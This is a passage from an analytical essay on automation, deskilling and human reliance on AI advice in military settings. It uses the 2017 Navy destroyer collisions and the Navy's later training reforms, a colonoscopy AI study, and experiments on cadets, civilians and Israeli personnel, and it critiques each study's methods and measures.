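In 2017, two US Navy destroyers, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The Navy discovered that many of its junior officers could not reliably drive a ship, a more basic skill than interpreting ambiguous tracks within seconds, as the Patriot crews had to do. The Navy planned to triple the officers' initial training and began to test their skills, so this case provides measurements that the Patriot case lacks.

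The destroyers carried conventional automation, such as digital steering controls and radar that plots other vessels, so this evidence is not about modern AI.

### How the McCain lost control of its steering

On the morning of 21 August 2017, the McCain was heading for Singapore at 18 knots through very busy waters. Professional Mariner reports that the captain wanted one sailor to steer and another to work the throttles, so that neither would be overwhelmed. The ship's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System had touch screens that let sailors at different consoles take control of the rudder or either propeller. Moving throttle control to a second console should have been routine, but somebody moved the steering there as well. It is unclear who did this, according to Ralph Soule, who summarised the official investigation on his blog. Both sailors involved said they were transferring only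 the throttles.

The helmsman's console no longer controlled the rudder, and the bridge team believed the steering had failed. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the collision, describes what followed. The crew could not hold the ship's course. The two throttles were at different settings, producing unbalanced thrust, and sailors at a separate steering position briefly turned the rudder to port. The McCain swung left into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists ten dead, 48 injured and more than $223 million in damage.

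The crew in this accident had lost track of which console controlled what, much as the Patriot tactical director had lost track of what his launchers would do. Automation bias does not explain the accident, because no machine had recommended the turn.

The steering system was also in its backup manual mode. The NTSB found that this mode let one console take over the steering without confirmation at the other. The captain had grown used to the backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. By avoiding those functions, he also gave up their safeguards. Crews need to practise with a manual mode for it to be a useful fallback.

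### Training or software

The NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. According to its findings, which PassageMaker reprinted, training had not ensured that the crew could transfer steering between consoles, and the written procedures did not explain how. Soule adds that sailors could qualify without ever demonstrating a transfer of control. Several of those on watch had come from another warship whose steering controls were "significantly different", according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. These sailors had probably never learned the skill this ship required, rather than learned it and lost it.

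The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the accident began with the way the Navy bought its software. Military software projects usually follow a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials set the requirements and contractors then design, build, test and deliver the product. Users have little say until testing.

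Ding thinks this leads to accidents in three ways. Developers produce confusing interfaces because they do not know how operators work. They also miss hazards that operators would have pointed out. And when testing reveals a problem, correcting it may be too expensive because the basic design is already set.

The McCain fits much of this account. The Navy announced the contract for the navigation system in 2008, and its own human-factors engineers took no part in modernising it. Crews regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and they ignored fault warnings that they found hard to interpret. When the Navy finally surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 it announced that it would install mechanical throttles. Ding complains that there is no evidence that users were involved in the redesign, but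 the new throttles are what the crews had asked for.

His argument is convincing as a correction to the Navy's initial response, which was to blame the crew, but less convincing as a ranking of causes. He accepts that better training or better decisions on the day could have partly made up for the design, and he reports that the watchstanders were acutely fatigued. He does not compare how often crews made similar mistakes on ships with and without the system. The Fitzgerald's crew showed a poor understanding of their radar, according to Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018), and new throttles would not have helped with that.

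### A course the Navy had cut

Surface warfare officers drive the Navy's ships early in their careers and may later command them. In 2003, the Navy replaced new officers' six-month course of classroom lessons and simulators with software that they were supposed to study aboard their first ship. This saved about $50 million a year, according to *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Navy had no measure of how the change affected officers' performance. In 2010, GAO recommended that the Navy introduce one, and the Navy agreed but did not do so. It returned to classrooms and simulators in late 2010.

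Officers also had too few chances to learn at sea. Cunha and Dearth (2019) report in *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* that the Navy had recruited more junior officers than its ships had places for, so these officers competed for time on the bridge. An officer who joined a ship during a long maintenance period might not go to sea for a year. Automation was therefore only one possible reason for officers' weak skills, and perhaps not the main one.

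After the collisions, the Navy expanded the ship-driving part of officers' early training. GAO's figures show most of the increase coming from new courses.

| Course | Hours before the collisions | Hours in 2019 | Hours planned for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic course for new officers | 113 | 126 | 126 |
| New course before the first sea tour | None | 158 | 241 |
| New course after the first sea tour | None | None | 102 |
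| Advanced course after the first sea tour | 61 | 77 | 66 |
| Total | 174 | 361 | 535 |

The Navy expected to spend about $467 million through fiscal year 2025 on the new courses and two simulator centres. It raised radar instruction in the basic course from 2 hours to 11. It also planned to send new officers to ships that would be operational for 15 of the officers' first 18 months. From September 2018, it required officers to record each watch, special manoeuvre and simulator session in a logbook.

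The Navy introduced ten skill checks at set points in an officer's career, and failing some of them can end that career. Before 2018, department heads who wanted to qualify for command could retake a ship-handling test until they passed. That year the Navy limited them to three attempts, and five of the 256 it assessed lost the chance to advance.

### The 2018 competency check

Between January and March 2018, the Surface Warfare Officers School tested 164 randomly chosen officers from 61 ships. All were on their first tour and had qualified as officer of the deck, the person in charge of the bridge during a watch. They had to take part. The officers took written tests on navigation rules and seamanship, then handled a busy scenario in a simulator while a former commanding officer assessed them. They had to agree in writing not to disclose the questions or the scenario, which made it harder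 for later candidates to rehearse.

The assessors had no concerns about 27 officers, some concerns about 108, and significant concerns about 29. School officials told GAO that the last group probably should not have held the qualification, partly because they had broken fundamental rules of ship driving. Officers generally knew the navigation rules but struggled to apply them, especially in poor visibility. Most kept clear of other ships, but those who got into imminent danger of collision often could not act quickly enough to escape.

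Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the surface force in the Pacific, called the results "sobering" in his message to the fleet. He was more relaxed in public, where he told Defense News that the Navy had found an ordinary bell curve. He also told The Washington Times (2018) that the review had deliberately tested the least experienced officers and did not determine whether they were safe. But a bell curve only shows how officers compare with one another, not whether the average officer is good enough. The officers tested were also already qualified to take charge of a bridge.

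Without comparable scores from earlier officers, the Navy could not tell from the check whether skills had declined, or whether automation was the cause. The check also did not measure unaided skill, because the officers could use an automatic radar plotting aid. Several had trouble with the radar itself, so their weakness was partly in using the equipment, as well as in the judgement it was meant to support.

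### Experience and skill

In the 2018 data, Cunha and Dearth found that officers who had spent more days on the bridge and done more special manoeuvres, such as anchoring, scored higher in the simulator. This correlation suggests that practice helped, but captains may have given more opportunities to officers who were already good.

A second round weakened the finding. In *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*, Cunha and Salazar (2020) analysed the 2019 assessments of 66 officers and found no correlation between experience and proficiency, although officers with more knowledge still tended to score higher. The sample was small and the officers reported their own experience, so the study could have missed a real relationship.

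In the same survey, the median officer had 200 hours of that experience, but those near the bottom had 18 and those near the top had 855. Most had not stood a watch in the previous 90 days. The Navy requires much more of its pilots. Those with under 20 years' experience must fly 100 hours a year, including 40 in each half-year, and do at least half of the minimum in a real aircraft.

GAO reported no improvement among the 38 officers the Navy had assessed by July 2019. Their scores were distributed almost exactly like the 2018 scores. These officers had taken the basic course in 2017, before the school changed it, so their scores do not reflect the reforms.

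The Navy had more encouraging results from a pilot of its new course. It gave the same assessment to 18 graduates who had never served at sea, and some did better than qualified officers with over a year of experience. But the pilot was small, and the graduates had an advantage in a simulator test because they had just spent weeks in a simulator. The result does not show how they would perform on a real bridge a year later.

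### Whether the Navy could tell if training worked

In 2019 GAO concluded that the Navy could not evaluate its investment. Senior officials said it could take 16 years or more to learn whether the changes had produced better commanding officers. GAO wanted evidence sooner and identified four gaps.

The Navy did not systematically ask officers across the fleet whether their training had prepared them for their jobs. It planned to stop the independent competency checks after 2021, although the first graduates of the full new course would not finish their first sea tour until 2024. It proposed replacing the checks with a test at the end of another course, but that test would partly measure what officers had just learned in that course.

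Captains also lacked a common standard for qualifying officers of the deck. In one of GAO's group discussions, officers said they had qualified without standing a watch at sea. The Navy had no specific plan for analysing the new logbooks, which some officers filled in carelessly or not at all.

GAO has since closed all four recommendations as implemented. The Navy gave captains standard criteria and by early 2023 had begun regular surveys. It replaced the fleet-wide checks with its ten career checks, which assess more than 1,500 officers a year as officer of the deck. At GAO's suggestion, it holds these checks before any further training, so they measure what officers have retained from earlier training and time at sea.

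By February 2024, a Navy programme called SEXTANT had analysed logbook records from over 1,400 officers and compared their experience with their assessment scores. The Navy has used the results to help decide how many hours on the bridge an officer needs to qualify.

This is a far better system than the Army had for its Patriot crews. But GAO closes a recommendation once an agency has put the process in place, and its follow-up does not report whether officers' scores have risen. Even if they have, the effect of the simulators will be hard to separate from that of extra time at sea, because the Navy changed both at once. Cunha and Dearth cite a similar criticism of flight-simulator studies, many of which gave the simulator group more total practice than the comparison group.

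### Celestial navigation as a fallback

Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon or stars above the horizon. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching it when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary, then resumed about 15 years later. Mark Hagerott, a former Navy officer, writes in *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* that all the academy's students now receive basic instruction in it. He argues that armed forces should keep such skills as a safeguard against an enemy corrupting many networked devices at once, since a navigator's training cannot be hacked.

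He gives no figures for how much time the Academy spends on the subject or how well its graduates can do it. The initial lessons need not take long. A ten-hour course would add less than 2 per cent to the 535 hours of ship-driving training that the Navy planned. Keeping people in practice is the larger burden. Cunha and Dearth cite a 1990 study which found that Marine Corps pilots using manual bombing systems were more accurate if they had flown in the previous week. One hour of practice a year for each of the Navy's roughly 8,400 surface warfare officers would total about four working years. A navy could instead train just one or two people per ship to a high standard, but the ship would then depend on having them aboard.

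Not every displaced skill deserves this investment. Celestial navigation is a reasonable candidate because an enemy can jam satellite signals over a wide area, and the stars give sailors an independent way to find their position. The method is also fast enough for a ship in mid-ocean if the sky is clear. It would not have helped the McCain, whose crew needed to regain control within minutes.

The simpler skills used to navigate near land may deserve more practice. Hagerott cites the grounding of the USS Guardian, whose crew relied too heavily on satellite positions and digital charts and failed to check them by eye. Looking for shoal water and taking bearings on landmarks are also useful outside emergencies, so officers can practise them during normal watches. However, Hagerott accepts that restoring manual skills is impractical for many ship systems. For those, he suggests basic backup controls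 that would keep the lights on and get the ship home.

### Doctors after the introduction of AI

The best-known evidence that AI itself can cause deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspected growths on live video of the bowel, much as the analyst's software draws a box around a lorry. The researchers examined how well doctors performed without the software after they had become used to it.

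One study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result.

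However, the study was observational, and the doctors examined different patients in the two periods. The centres also became busier, carrying out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas whether or not AI had affected their skill. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, below their unaided rate before AI was introduced. The software may have only partly made up for lost skill, or something else may have reduced detection in general.

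Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had come to expect a prompt from the AI. The study's results fit either explanation, and each would call for a different remedy. Testing the same doctors on matched sets of recorded examinations before and after they used AI would show more clearly whether they had become worse at recognising adenomas.

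No comparable military study appears to be public. The Navy's checks used a similar method, with independent assessors testing a random sample and repeating the test, but they began long after the Navy's bridges had become automated. To find out whether AI was eroding its analysts' skill, an armed force would have to test them unaided before introducing the software.

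## Cadets, civilians and serving soldiers: experiments on who follows wrong advice

Experimenters can test in minutes whether people follow wrong advice by giving them wrong advice on purpose. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with cadets, civilians and serving soldiers doing military tasks, and the results are mixed. Young civilians followed an AI's wrong advice more than twice as often as cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, while Israeli military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted human analysts. Course designers therefore need to know whether their trainees are likely to trust AI too much or too little.

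### The aircraft task

Two of the studies used the same exercise, in which participants decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

1. She practises on five clear pictures with no time limit and learns after each one whether she was right.
2. She then classifies ten more aircraft, five easier ones followed by five harder ones. She has 10 or 7 seconds for each, and the pictures partly or completely hide some of the features.
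3. After each first answer, she usually receives a recommendation from a supposed team member. The text describes this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.
4. She keeps her answer or changes it. In about one round in nine, a message says that the team could not reach her, and her first answer stands.

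Chance determines who gives the advice, how the text describes its testing and whether it is right.

Because participants answer twice, the researchers can see what the advice changed. In the easier rounds, a participant who starts with the right answer and switches after receiving wrong advice has made a commission error, since she could have checked the advice against the picture. It would be unfair to call the same switch an error of this kind in the harder rounds, where one feature is completely hidden and she may be unable to tell whether the advice is right. The exercise cannot detect omission errors, because a participant who receives no advice has no chance to revise her answer.

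The nine conditions seem to have been equally likely, which would make the aid right only half the time, no better than chance when there are two possible answers. The best policy was therefore to ignore the aid, but participants could not know this, and anyone who believed it had passed extensive tests had good reason to take its advice. The exercise measures how people respond to a description of a system rather than how well they learn a real system's strengths and weaknesses.

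### A curve from nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this exercise to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were nationally representative, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024.

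The researchers expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's AI background on an index from 0 to 1. Familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI) and experience (programming and using AI applications) each made up two fifths of the score, and a two-question quiz made up the rest. The researchers then estimated how likely people with different scores were to change their answer after receiving AI advice.

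| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four measures rose and then fell, as the theory predicted. People also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. They were more likely to switch for a human than for an AI when the text described the aid as extensively tested and trained, but the reverse was true when it described the aid as still in training.

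The table shows how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right or wrong. People at the peak accepted more bad advice and more good advice, so the peak does not by itself show automation bias. The switching rates also do not show that 16 per cent is closer to the right amount of reliance than 20 or 25 per cent. The claim that reliance at the far end of the curve is "appropriate" comes from the theory.

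The fall is also less certain than the rise. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions fully right, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on the index, so very few people scored near the top. Judging by Horowitz and Kahn's coefficients, the 16 per cent figure is the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the same equation gives about 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent predicted for the lowest score.

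Another difficulty is that many respondents could not do the task, or did not try. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice, whereas an imagery analyst with years of practice has her own judgment to weigh against the software's answer.

### What the curve implies for a short course

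The curve suggests that a little instruction could increase over-reliance. If an army gave every soldier an hour's introduction to AI, those who knew nothing before might move from the bottom of the curve towards the peak, knowing enough to feel comfortable with the software but too little to see where it fails. This is a reasonable concern for anyone planning a brief awareness course, but the study does not show that it would happen.

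Horowitz and Kahn surveyed each person once, so the people in the middle of the curve were not the same people as those at the bottom, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their jobs or general enthusiasm for technology. The index is also a poor measure of instruction. Someone could score in the middle by reading the news and using a translation app, whereas a good course might spend its hour on examples of the software making mistakes. To find out what a course does, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others.

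The effect of training also depends on the score at which reliance peaks, and the study's two estimates of that score differ. In the raw averages, the peak is near 0.2, about the typical respondent's score. If that is accurate, more instruction should reduce the typical adult's reliance. In the fitted equation, which adjusts for characteristics such as age and education, the peak is near 0.42, which is higher than at least three quarters of respondents scored. If the equation is more accurate, a short course would increase most people's reliance.

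### West Point cadets and young civilians

Horowitz and Kahn justified using civilians partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this kind of identification differently. They later tested that assumption with Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues offered the exercise to 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it for a very small amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

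The researchers saw reasons to expect either more or less over-reliance on AI in the military. Officers might over-rely on it because they are under pressure to decide quickly, know their own limits, or lack the technical knowledge to see the system's limits. But cadets might be less prone to this because they study military technology and decision-making and can expect to use such systems when lives are at stake.

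In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, in 3.9 per cent of trials against 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right and the error was impossible. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and beliefs about AI. The estimated error rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

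The difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 of these errors in total.

The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the aid was. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when the aid was described as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The civilians changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of trials, so the description made almost no difference to them. Both kinds of aid were right equally often in this exercise, so the description did not help participants judge the advice. In a headquarters, however, it is sensible to rely more on a system that has passed its tests, and the cadets' behaviour looks like a step towards calibrated reliance.

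Their opinions were similarly mixed. Cadets were more likely than civilians to say that AI has many beneficial uses, but also to call it dangerous. The largest difference of practical relevance was about accuracy. Among civilians, those who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. People who doubt that AI is more accurate than humans will be slower to defer to it, even if they have learned nothing about how it fails.

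### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's military education and its teaching about AI probably contributed to the gap, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove this.

West Point selects its students, and those students have chosen a military career, so the groups may have differed before any training began. The researchers did not compare new cadets with those close to graduating, which would have helped show whether attitudes and error rates change during the course. They also did not record how much AI instruction each cadet had received.

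The samples also differed in their share of men, which was 72 per cent among the cadets and 43 per cent among the civilians. The regression adjusts for sex, but not for the difference between cadets at an American academy and young people from nine countries.

The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the pictures had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. But they say greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background. Young civilians would also have had some of that exposure by 2025, and might have answered differently then.

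Skill at the task is at least as good an explanation as AI education. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The cadets therefore had better grounds for keeping their first answer when the aid disagreed, whatever they knew about AI. If the aid is right half the time regardless of what the participant thinks, it is wrong in 77 per cent of its disagreements with someone as accurate as the cadets, and in 52 per cent of those with someone as accurate as the civilians.

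The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. But five practice rounds measure skill only crudely, because a capable person can easily make one or two slips and a guesser can easily get four right. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest may show up as an effect of attending West Point. A difference in motivation could also be mistaken for such an effect, since future officers may have taken the exercise more seriously than members of the public answering a survey.

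If teaching about AI had protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have made fewer errors, but AI background did not predict errors in the regression. This counts against the explanation, though not decisively. The researchers modelled a straight-line relationship between background and errors, which could miss one that rises and then falls, and the quiz and questions about apps may not measure what cadets learn in class.

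Kahn and colleagues also suggest that the cadets were further along the curve from the earlier study, past the peak of over-reliance. Whether they were depends on how the peak is estimated. With the original weights, the cadets' average background score would be about 0.39, which is well past the peak in the raw averages but almost exactly at the peak in the fitted equation. If the fitted equation is right, the cadets should have switched most, but they switched less than the civilians, so the curve cannot explain their results.

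The comparison still shows that a group of future officers can resist wrong advice much better than civilians of the same age, which undermines the earlier assumption that the public can stand in for military operators. It does not show whether the cadets' selection, education or motivation is responsible, so another army that copied West Point's AI teaching could not expect the same result.

### A problem with the aversion figures

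Kahn and colleagues also report nearly equal algorithm aversion among cadets and civilians, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. This would be important for trainers, but the figures may not measure aversion.

The researchers say they looked at trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. They defined following the AI as switching to its answer, and counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not follow it. But the published totals, 1,592 trials for civilians and 516 for cadets, seem to include all the easier trials with AI advice. Each of the 702 civilians had five easier rounds, and about four ninths of rounds included AI advice, which gives about 1,560 trials. The same calculation for the 236 cadets gives about 524. Since the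 AI was right half the time, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these trials.

If so, the coding counts people as having rejected the AI even when they gave the right answer, received advice that agreed with it and kept their answer, because they did not switch. In the trials with right advice, this would put "aversion" at about 90 per cent in both groups.

The table gives a rough correction, which assumes that half the advice was wrong and that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice. It shows how the results change as the count narrows to the trials in which each error was possible.

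| What the percentage counts | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, out of all easier AI trials (published) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, out of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Followed wrong advice, out of trials where it contradicted a right first answer | about 10% | about 35% |
| Did not follow right advice, out of all easier AI trials (published) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
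| Did not follow right advice, out of trials with right advice | about 89% | about 90% |
| Did not follow right advice, out of trials where it contradicted a wrong first answer | about 50% | about 80% |

By this calculation, the gap in over-reliance is larger than the published figures suggest. The conclusion about aversion also changes, because cadets who had made a mistake accepted correction about half the time, and civilians only about a fifth of the time. The cadets would then have been better both at rejecting wrong advice and at accepting correct advice.

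These numbers are illustrative. Time pressure may have made first answers less accurate than practice answers, and the correction for the cadets rests on about 60 trials. The researchers could settle the question by recounting from their data. The paper's other figures do not help, because its summary tables give switching rates of 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets, while its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent without explaining the difference.

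A recount would also affect the paper's claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. If most of the cases counted as aversion were actually agreement, the study would not give trainers good evidence that under-reliance is the bigger problem.

Even a corrected figure would not necessarily show aversion to AI. Kahn and colleagues point out that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. And if a source is right only half the time, a person who rejects its correct advice has not rejected a reliable source. To measure aversion properly, the exercise would need an aid that is clearly better than the participants and a way for them to discover this.

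### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A much larger military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), supports the idea that soldiers distrust AI. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, wrote it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested the replica in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

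The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a project in which participants assess intelligence about a target, provided by either AI or human analysts. They might defer to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer the analysts because they worry about the AI's limitations and who is accountable for a mistake.

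Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers rather than software, particularly when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations, but he criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming, without evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations.

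His criticism is fair, and the study has strengths. Its participants belonged to a military that uses such systems, and they faced a decision much closer to real targeting than sorting pictures of aircraft. However, it measured whether people treated AI differently from human analysts, not whether they accepted too many bad recommendations.

People can be more suspicious of AI than of their colleagues and still not be suspicious enough of either. Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes, of which 30 should not go ahead. They approve 80 when the intelligence comes from analysts and 75 when it comes from AI, so by the study's measure they show aversion to AI. But only 70 of the strikes are sound, so they approved at least ten bad ones when the intelligence came from analysts and at least five when it came from AI.

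The word "aversion" also implies a mistake, which the difference in approvals does not establish. If an officer cannot see how the software chose a target, it may be sensible for her to hesitate before approving a strike that would kill many civilians. Whether she is too cautious depends on how often the system is right in such cases.

According to the abstract, features of explainable AI, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation. This is an improvement if the added detail helps officers approve sound strikes and reject unsound ones, but not if it only makes the AI more persuasive, so that officers approve more strikes of both kinds. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. To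 distinguish these effects, a test would have to include wrong recommendations with plausible explanations and measure whether officers reject them.

Accounts of the war in Gaza seem to conflict with the experiment's results. A reader commenting on Schneier's post noted that the paper mentions reports of operators approving Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The reader also wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

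Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably incorrect. They instead attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders would accept under their rules of engagement. If commanders have already decided that a certain score is good enough, an operator who approves quickly may be following policy. Teaching the operator about automation bias would then change little, because the commanders' decision is the one that needs examining.

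### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes experiments from August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The team found no clear sign that its AI had any influence, whereas in the Israeli study the source of the intelligence affected people's decisions.

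Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy, and the gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. Each showed a stranger holding a gun or something harmless, and the trainee either clicked to shoot or let the clip finish.

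Each clip had correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a commercial product that draws boxes around objects and names them. The researchers compared how often trainees made the decision that the rules of engagement required in each case.

The labels made no statistically significant difference in any of the four analyses, which covered two sets of clips at two levels of picture quality. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees relied on what they could see. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

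Finding no effect is weak evidence that there was none, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter to an army. With 81 people and four separate analyses, the estimates are imprecise. In one analysis, the 95 per cent interval for correct labels ranges from lowering the odds of a right decision by about a quarter to more than tripling them.

The trainees' own visual judgement was more worrying. In the first set of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers used a standard logit model, their estimates for the sharper pictures imply that trainees made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera, which means they usually shot a person who posed no threat.

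Dobos and colleagues describe the correct decision in their scenarios as fairly obvious and see the trainees as confident in their own perception. But in these clips that confidence was often misplaced, and a correct label could have helped. If the labels made no difference, then wrong labels did not mislead the trainees, but correct ones did not help them either.

In a longer report on the same project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the conclusion to relatively simple situations in which operators feel confident in what they see. They consider some of the ethical worry and some of the optimism about such software premature. The estimates are too imprecise to provide a strong test of either.

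### Why the results differ

The studies asked people to do different things and counted reliance in different ways.

| Study | Participants | Decision | Measure of reliance | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Changing an answer after AI advice | Most switching at middling levels of AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Changing to the AI's wrong answer | Cadets err about half as often |
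| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve a strike or not | Approvals with AI compared with human intelligence | Fewer approvals with AI, until participants see more detail |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Shoot or not | Right decisions with correct, wrong or no labels | No detectable effect |

Two of the studies disagree less when their results are compared on the same measure. The Israeli researchers compared AI with human analysts. Kahn and colleagues' data allow the same comparison, and they found that West Point cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of trials after AI advice and 6.1 per cent after human advice, a difference that could easily be chance. On this measure, the cadets showed no preference for either source. They still differed from the Israeli personnel, but less than the headline findings of "automation bias" in one study and "aversion"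 in the other suggest.

The stakes may account for much of the remaining difference. A cadet loses nothing by misidentifying a picture, whereas an officer who approves a strike, even in a simulation, has to think about the people it might kill. The Israeli participants' preference for human intelligence was strongest when a strike might kill many people. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings.

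High stakes do not always push people towards caution, however. An officer who declines a strike usually has time to gather more information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide quickly and believed that a missile was homing in on them, so doing nothing seemed more dangerous. People probably lean towards or away from the machine depending on which error would hurt them more. An air-defence crew and a targeting cell could therefore need opposite corrections, even after taking the same course on AI.

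Participants also differed in what they could check. The Australian trainees saw the evidence on the same screen as the label. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide, although many civilians did little better than guessing. The Israeli participants at first had limited information about the basis for a recommendation, and their reluctance faded when they received more. These results are consistent with people using their own judgement when they have evidence to assess, and otherwise relying on how they feel about the source.

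Warnings alone do not explain the pattern. Skitka's students followed their aid's wrong advice despite a similar warning, but they were handling several flight tasks at once, while the Australian trainees watched a single scene. A warning may be enough when checking takes no effort, but no help to a busy operator.

None of the experiments gave participants months of work with software that was nearly always right, which is when people have the strongest reason to stop checking. In the aircraft and Australian exercises, participants made about a dozen decisions or fewer. Volume also matters. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. An officer who carefully weighs her first AI recommendation in an experiment may treat the fiftieth of the day very differently. The findings therefore describe initial reactions,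 and a commander whose staff have used the same system for a year cannot take reassurance from them.

### What the trainees need to learn

A course that warns all staff about automation bias assumes that they all rely too much on AI. That assumption was reasonable for the young civilians, less so for the cadets, and possibly wrong for the Israeli personnel, at least for strikes with high collateral damage. More warnings could do harm if people already discount sound advice. A force would do better to test its own staff with both right and wrong recommendations, to see how they err, before it writes the syllabus.

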